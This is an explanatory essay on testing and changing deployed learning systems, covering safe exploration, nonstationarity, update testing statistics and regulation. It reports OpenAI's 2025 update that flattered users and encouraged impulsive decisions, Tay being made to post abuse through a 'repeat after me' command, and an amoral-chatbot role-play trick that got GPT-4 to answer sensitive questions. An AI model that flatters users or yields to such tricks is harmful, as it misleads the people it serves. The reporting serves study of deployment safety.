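A video service that recommends only proven videos gets no evidence about whether a new one is good. If 3 of 10 viewers liked one video and 300 of 1,000 liked another, both have an observed approval rate of 30%. In a standard Bayesian estimate, the standard deviation of the approval rate is about 13 percentage points for the first video and about 1.4 for the second, so showing the first video again provides far more information.

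Google researchers have described two systems that use this kind of uncertainty. In *Item Level Exploration Traffic Allocation in Large-scale Recommendation Systems*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) predict how easily each new item will find an audience and use this to decide how often to show it. They report that new content became significantly easier to discover on a large live service. In *Item-centric Exploration for Cold Start Problem*, Wang, Gao and Bhadury (2025) look for the best users for each new item instead of the best item for each user. In live tests, users were more satisfied with the new content they saw.

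Neither result shows that exploration is worthwhile in the long run. *Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems* (2019) warns that a field test may favour popular items even when less familiar ones would bring in more sales later. An ordinary comparison between users who see exploratory recommendations and users who don't can also understate the value of exploration. If exploration discovers a good video, the service can soon recommend it to both groups, so the comparison misses this shared benefit while still counting the first group's losses from exploration.

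To measure the benefit of exploration, a service would have to divide its videos as well as its users, so that discoveries in one group don't affect recommendations in the other. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) treats this as a problem of experiment design. A performance floor based on short-term clicks would immediately reflect any clicks lost to exploration, but might never reflect the benefit.

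### When the surroundings drift

All these guarantees assume that old records still describe the world. Suppose the shop tried a new page, found that it earned 6 a day when the old page earned 10, and dropped it. Later, customers' tastes change and the new page would earn 15. The old page still earns 10, so the shop can't detect the change from its records and has to try the new page again to find out.

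The performance floor limits how often the shop can retest a rejected page. Once the old evidence about a page is out of date, the shop has to allow for the page earning nothing, so it can run only one such trial every 20 days. Retesting ten rejected pages once each takes 200 days. If tastes change every 100 days, the shop can't retest them all before tastes change again unless it lowers the floor or finds a way to test pages on a small share of its visitors.

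The minimum can go out of date as the old page's earnings change. If the old page now earns 15, a minimum of 9.5 would allow a new page that earns about a third less. If the old page now earns 7, even the old page falls below the minimum. The shop therefore has to keep measuring its baseline, as Luo and colleagues did by running the old controller every other day.

*Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Jordan and colleagues, 2020) tests a policy's forecast performance. Suppose records suggest that a policy would have earned 14, 13, 12 and 11 a day over the last four weeks. Its average of 12.5 is above a baseline of 10, but if the trend continues, it will earn 9 a day in two weeks. A test on the forecast could therefore reject a policy that a test on the average would accept. The method assumes smooth change, so a sudden break in the trend can make the forecast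 wrong.

Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning Methods for Nonstationary Environments*, surveys methods for learning safely in changing surroundings and sorts them by how they adapt:

- *Passive* methods keep the system in conditions it already knows. They fail if everything changes.
- *Reactive* methods update the policy as new data arrive, and some periodically restart their estimates. They lag behind the change.
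- *Quick* methods infer the current conditions, such as ice on a road, and adjust the policy to suit them.
- *Proactive* methods also forecast the next conditions.

Most of these methods assume that change is slow. All but two of the methods reviewed allow some violations, and those two need an advance description of what to avoid. Even a fixed rule can become unsafe when conditions change. Tomashevskiy gives the example of a 40-mile-an-hour speed limit, which may be dangerously slow on a motorway and dangerously fast off-road.

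He also found no work that treated the speed of adaptation as a safety limit, although a car that adapts too slowly may crash before it has adapted. A few months later, *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (2026) proposed such a limit and safety rules that change with the inferred conditions.

### Remembering the safety rule

In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026), Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues tested whether learners keep to a safety rule when their task changes. A simulated robot arm had to close a tap, press a button and close a drawer, then repeat all three tasks. A coffee mug stood in the way, and the researchers measured unsafe behaviour at each step by the mug's tilt in degrees.

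Safe EWC, one of the paper's own methods, tries to preserve what the learner already knows. After each task, it records the value w* of every weight in the policy network and estimates the weight's importance F. Later training adds a penalty proportional to F × (w − w*)² for each weight, where w is the current value, so important weights change less. The method also subtracts five times the cost from the reward. The table gives averages over all tasks and five runs.

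| Method | Tasks completed | Total cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, which ignores cost | 89% | 112,210 |
| CPO | 85% | 68,818 |
| PPO with a price on cost | 12% | 55,758 |
| Safe EWC | 14% | 25,014 |
| CPPO-PID, which adjusts the price differently | 1% | 18,057 |

With CPO, violations jumped when the arm first switched from the tap to the button, although the rule about the mug hadn't changed. They jumped again when the arm later returned to the button. The first jump might only mean that the arm hadn't yet learned a safe route to the button. The second suggests that it had learned one and then forgotten it, as Coursey and colleagues conclude.

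Safe EWC avoided these jumps, but it completed few tasks, and an arm that seldom reaches the button has fewer chances to hit the mug. It did better with a simulated running robot that repeatedly lost and regained a leg, where it had the lowest cost of the eight methods and about 78% of plain PPO's reward. In the mug tasks, the standard deviations of the costs were often larger than the averages, so small differences in the table mean little.

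A learner in a changing world has to discard outdated knowledge about how things move while keeping its safety rules. Coursey and colleagues tried to help the learner forget unsafe behaviour by giving less protection to the weights linked to it, but this didn't reliably reduce violations. They also assumed that the learner knows when each task begins, whereas a cooling controller isn't told when a valve starts to stick. If the controller no longer varies the valve's setting, its data may never show the fault.

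## How far a released system may change

Luo and colleagues retrained a cooling controller every day, which let it adapt to changes in the building. But retraining also changed the network's weights, the numbers learned in training, so any test from the week before had been run on a different version. This left the engineers with less evidence about the version in use.

Anyone who releases a learning system must choose between adaptability and predictability. A system that keeps learning can correct its mistakes, but last month's tests may no longer be a good guide to how it behaves today. Stopping the learning keeps those tests relevant but leaves the remaining mistakes uncorrected.

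### What changes after release

A language model's answer depends on its weights w, any memory m stored from earlier sessions, the context c of the current session, and the request x. A test records the answer for one combination of these. After release, different kinds of change affect different parts of the combination.

| Change | Example | Do earlier tests still apply? |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | The developer replaces the model with an updated one | No |
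| Learning from use | A program adjusts its own weights after each conversation | Only until the next adjustment |
| Stored memory | An assistant keeps notes about a user and reads them in later sessions | Yes, if the tests included such notes |
| Context within a session | An agent reads a long web page before it acts | Yes, if the tests included such contexts |

Memory and context do not change a model's weights, so a developer can test their effects before release by supplying sample notes and conversations. But even 20 yes-or-no facts about a user can combine in over a million ways. Tests with an empty memory apply only to new users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that memory sometimes made the company's model flatter users more, though the company had no evidence of a broad increase.

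Memory can also change an agent's behavior in much the same way as learning. An agent that stores the note "refunds don't need a receipt" may act on it in every later session. Someone who finds the note can delete it, but a wrong lesson in a network's weights is much harder to find and remove.

Developers can also change the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede each conversation. Such a change does not alter the weights either, but it affects every user at once, so it needs new tests.

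### What 3,000 clean tests establish

If a version fails each test independently with probability p, the chance that it passes all n tests is (1 − p)^n. With p at 0.1% and n at 3,000, this is about 5%. A developer who sees no failures in 3,000 tests can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.1%.

If n tests produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n. Showing that a failure happens less than once in a million uses therefore takes about 3 million tests without a failure. A single failure in 3,000 tests raises the limit from 0.10% to about 0.16%.

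Even a 0.1% failure rate can cause a lot of harm in a popular product. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a 2025 statement, said ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. If each asked one question a week, that rate would produce 500,000 failures.

The calculation also requires the test results to be independent and the tests to resemble real use. Suppose a developer runs 100 questions 30 times each, and a model that passes a question once always passes it. The 3,000 results then contain only 100 independent ones, and the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3%. Or suppose that 1% of real requests are in a language missing from the tests. The model might fail on all of them, so the overall limit rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%.

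An update needs fresh evidence because the failure rate p may have changed. If the developer runs only 300 tests on the new version and it passes them all, the upper limit on p is 1%, however many tests the old version passed. As with repeated policy updates, the risk of passing a bad version also adds up. To keep the total risk at 5% over 20 versions that each fail 0.1% of the time, a developer needs to run about 6,000 tests on each version.

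Old evidence can still help if the update changes very little. Suppose both versions give the same answers to 3,000 fresh questions drawn from real use. They probably differ on fewer than 0.1% of questions, so the failure rate has probably risen by no more than 0.1 percentage points. If earlier tests put the old failure rate at no more than 0.1%, the new rate is at most 0.2%, with at least 90% confidence because either limit could be wrong. A program that adjusts its weights after every conversation changes too quickly for either approach, unless the developer freezes a copy and tests that.

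### Why keep a system fixed, and why let it learn

If a system doesn't change after release, every test and every month of use adds to what people know about the same version. An auditor can examine the version that customers use. After an accident, investigators can run it again on the same inputs to look for the cause. A fault that one hospital finds is a warning to every other hospital with that version. Users also can't retrain the system by feeding it bad examples.

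The best argument for letting a system learn after release is that the evidence for a fixed system also goes out of date as its surroundings change. A program that reads X-rays may perform worse when a hospital buys a new scanner, even if the program stays the same.

In the 2025 paper *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, expect AI systems to rely less on data from people and to improve by interacting with the world (summarised in VentureBeat's *The era of experience will unleash self-learning AI agents across the web*). They suggest this could improve safety. A learning agent could notice that a piece of hardware had failed and work around it, while a fixed one might carry on as before. They add that experience could help correct a badly chosen reward, because the agent could adjust when people showed concern.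 They concede that agents acting on their own for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene.

Silver and Sutton make a strong case that systems need new experience, but a weaker one that a system must change its own weights while in use. A developer can collect experience from a released system, train a copy on it, and release the copy after testing. This is slower than updating the weights in use, but the delay hardly matters if a shop's customers change their tastes over a year and testing takes a week. If a drone loses a rotor in flight, however, a new version next week is too late. Even for the drone, the developer may be able to train and test a policy before release that adjusts to a lost rotor without changing its weights.

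### Tay

In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot for young adults in the United States, on Twitter. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*, Microsoft promised on Tay's website that the chatbot would get smarter the more people chatted with it. Within 24 hours Tay was posting racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline.

Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) describes the filters, stress tests and studies with varied groups of users that preceded the release of its chatbot Tay. The company also had experience with XiaoIce, a chatbot that some 40 million people were using in China. But the studies left out the condition that mattered, a coordinated group of people trying to make Tay misbehave. Microsoft admitted that it had prepared for many kinds of abuse but overlooked this one.

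Tay provides mixed evidence against letting a released system learn from users, though people often cite it as a warning. *TayTweets with Trolls*, from Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute, says that Tay used people's replies to refine its conversational model. However, The Johns Hopkins News-Letter's *Microsoft creates human-like chatbot* (2016) reports that anyone could tweet "repeat after me" and have Tay post the words that followed. A chatbot with fixed weights could have the same fault, so freezing Tay would have stopped users from teaching it new abuse but would not have stopped them from using this command to make it post abuse.

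### ChatGPT between March and June 2023

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the same questions to the March and June versions of two models behind ChatGPT. The table shows some of the results as percentages.

| Test | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly says whether a number is prime | 84.0 | 51.1 | 49.6 | 76.2 |
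| Writes code that runs as delivered | 52.0 | 10.0 | 22.0 | 2.0 |
| Writes correct code, once extra text is removed | 52.0 | 70.0 | 46.0 | 48.0 |
| Directly answers sensitive questions it should refuse | 21.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 |

The code results show that a model can improve and still break a product. In June, GPT-4 solved more of the problems, but it put formatting marks around its code even when told to write only code. A person could ignore the marks, but a program that ran the answer directly would fail.

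The prime-number result caused the most argument. The study's first version used 500 numbers, all of them prime, and many readers took the result as proof that GPT-4 had become less able. AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* objected that this confused ability with behaviour. It reported a test on 500 numbers that weren't prime, in which the March version called nearly all of them prime and the June version called nearly all of them composite. It argued that both versions were guessing and that the update had changed only which answer they guessed.

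The later version of the study, which supplies the figures in the table, includes 500 composite numbers, and the March version of the model still does well, but this doesn't settle the argument. Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, and about 82% of those are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. A model that checked only for these factors and called every other number prime would score about 91% on the whole test. The critics had left out every number with a factor below 30, so the same model would get all their composites wrong. A score of 84% could therefore come from a model that checks for a few easy factors and otherwise guesses.

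The critics are right that the study doesn't show a loss of ability, and Zou himself told Scientific American in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was hard to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse. But a change in behaviour is enough to make earlier tests less useful. AI as Normal Technology also argues that such a change matters, since an application built around the old behaviour may stop working.

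A small change in average accuracy can hide many changed answers. Between the March and June versions of GPT-4, accuracy on questions from a US medical exam fell 4.2 points, from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of the answers changed. The June version could therefore have got up to 8.2% of the questions newly wrong and 4% newly right. Some answers would have changed without an update, because these models choose words partly at random. When Chen and colleagues checked this on opinion questions, two runs of the same GPT-3.5 version differed on 2.8% to 7.0% of answers, while the March and June versions differed on 27%.

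### The flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI updated ChatGPT's main model on 24 and 25 April 2025, and the new version was markedly more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes to training that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

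Before release, OpenAI ran automated tests of ability and behaviour, safety tests, hands-on checks by experts and a trial with a small number of users. The automated tests generally looked good, and users in the trial seemed to like the model. Some experts said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company released it anyway, and later called this the wrong decision.

None of the formal tests measured flattery. The safety tests that could block a release mainly covered harm by malicious users, but this model could harm users who had no bad intent. Passing any number of those tests therefore put no upper limit on how often the model would flatter users.

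The user trial had a different weakness. It judged the model partly by thumbs-up ratings and by which answers people preferred, much the same kind of signal that training had just rewarded. A larger trial wouldn't have helped, because if people prefer flattering answers, asking more people only makes the wrong conclusion look more certain. The experts' vague unease was better evidence because it didn't depend on those signals, though a developer who always treated such unease as a reason to stop would release very little.

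OpenAI has since said that it will test for flattery before each release, treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a release, and give its experts' impressions more weight.

### Releasing in stages, and going back

By Sunday 27 April, two days after the release, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which it still had in working order, and the restoration took about a day.

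A staged release limits how many people a fault affects at first. An update that does harm in one conversation in 10,000 has about a 74% chance of passing 3,000 tests without showing the fault. If the product has 10 million conversations a day and the developer releases the update to 1% of them, it will do harm about ten times a day, often enough to notice. A full release would do harm about 1,000 times a day.

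The developer still has to recognise the harm. The flattering model passed its small trial because the trial didn't measure the right thing. Slow harms are even harder to recognise. If people become dependent on a chatbot over six months, a two-week trial won't reveal it.

Restoring a model's old weights doesn't undo all the effects of an update. If an update made the model flatter users, and it stored a note that one user's business plan was brilliant, the old model would read that note in the next session, so the developer may have to restore the memories too. Neither step would reverse decisions the user may already have made, such as quitting a job to pursue the plan.

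A developer can roll back a system that learns from use only if they have saved earlier weights, and restoring those weights also discards everything the system has learned since, good and bad. Saving copies more often reduces this loss, but each copy is a slightly different version with its own failure rate.

### Staying with an old version

Developers can also let customers choose when to switch to a new version. A pinned version is a dated copy of a model that a customer can keep using while others move to a newer one, so the customer's own tests stay relevant. In 2023, according to AI as Normal Technology, OpenAI kept pinned versions available for only a few months, after which applications had to switch to newer ones. Simon Willison, a software developer, complained that nobody could build dependable software on a platform that changed in undocumented ways every few months (Willison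 (2023)).

A pinned version also keeps its weaknesses. Chen and colleagues tried the well-known trick of asking a model to play an amoral chatbot. The March version of GPT-4 then directly answered 78% of the sensitive questions, and the June version 31%. A company that stayed with March to protect its code format would also have kept the version that was easier to trick. The weakness would have remained until the company had adapted and tested its own software for a newer version.

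### Changes approved in advance

Reviewing every update to a product slows improvements, but if a regulator reviews only the first version, the product in use may eventually differ from the one it approved. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lets manufacturers seek approval for future changes in advance. Under its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a manufacturer submits a device for approval together with a plan for changing it. The plan contains a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the plan is approved, the manufacturer can release changes that follow it without a new application.

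Suppose a company sells a program that finds skin cancer in photographs, and its plan allows yearly retraining on new images. The protocol might require a test on 200 new cancer cases to show, with 95% confidence, that the retrained version finds at least 90% of cancers. To pass, the version can miss at most 12. If it misses 13, the company can't release it under the plan, even though it found 93.5% of the cancers in the test. The company also can't keep retraining and retesting on the same 200 cases until a version passes, because that version might have passed by chance.

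The FDA recommends that a plan contain a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. The changes must keep the device within its intended use, so a plan for a skin-cancer program can't turn it into a program for eye disease. A significant change outside the plan probably needs a new application, and a manufacturer that departs from its plan may be selling the device illegally. FDA officials explained in the webinar *Final Guidance* (2025) that plans are optional. Each plan applies only to the version of the device approved with it.

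Under the guidance, the FDA will also consider plans for automatic updates, which it notes are more complex. It suggests that manufacturers set boundaries on how far an update may go, and asks whether every device will change in the same way or each will adapt to its own hospital. Local adaptation can multiply the testing. If 50 hospitals each have their own version and each version needs 200 fresh cancer cases, the total is 10,000 cases, and a small hospital may take years to see 200.

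Another rule limits gradual drift. Many devices reach the US market by comparison with one already on sale. If the older device has changed under a plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version before those changes. The changed version can be used for comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a later application. The FDA issued another edition of the guidance in August 2025, and Mondaq's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices* describes the same basic arrangement.

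The EU AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems, such as programs that screen job applicants. Under Article 43, a substantial modification requires a new assessment of whether the system meets the Act's requirements. If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. Article 15 also requires providers to reduce the risk that a system's biased outputs will influence its later inputs. For example, a hiring program that learns from a company's past hires may be learning from its own recommendations.

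The EU provision may be less strict in practice than the FDA's. For most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including hiring, the provider does the assessment itself, so no outside body has to judge whether the planned changes are too broad. These duties also don't apply yet, because an amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

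The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers only models that finish learning before approval, so it excludes those that keep learning in service. An airline can record data in flight, but the developer would have to retrain the model on the ground and show that the new version is safe before it flies.
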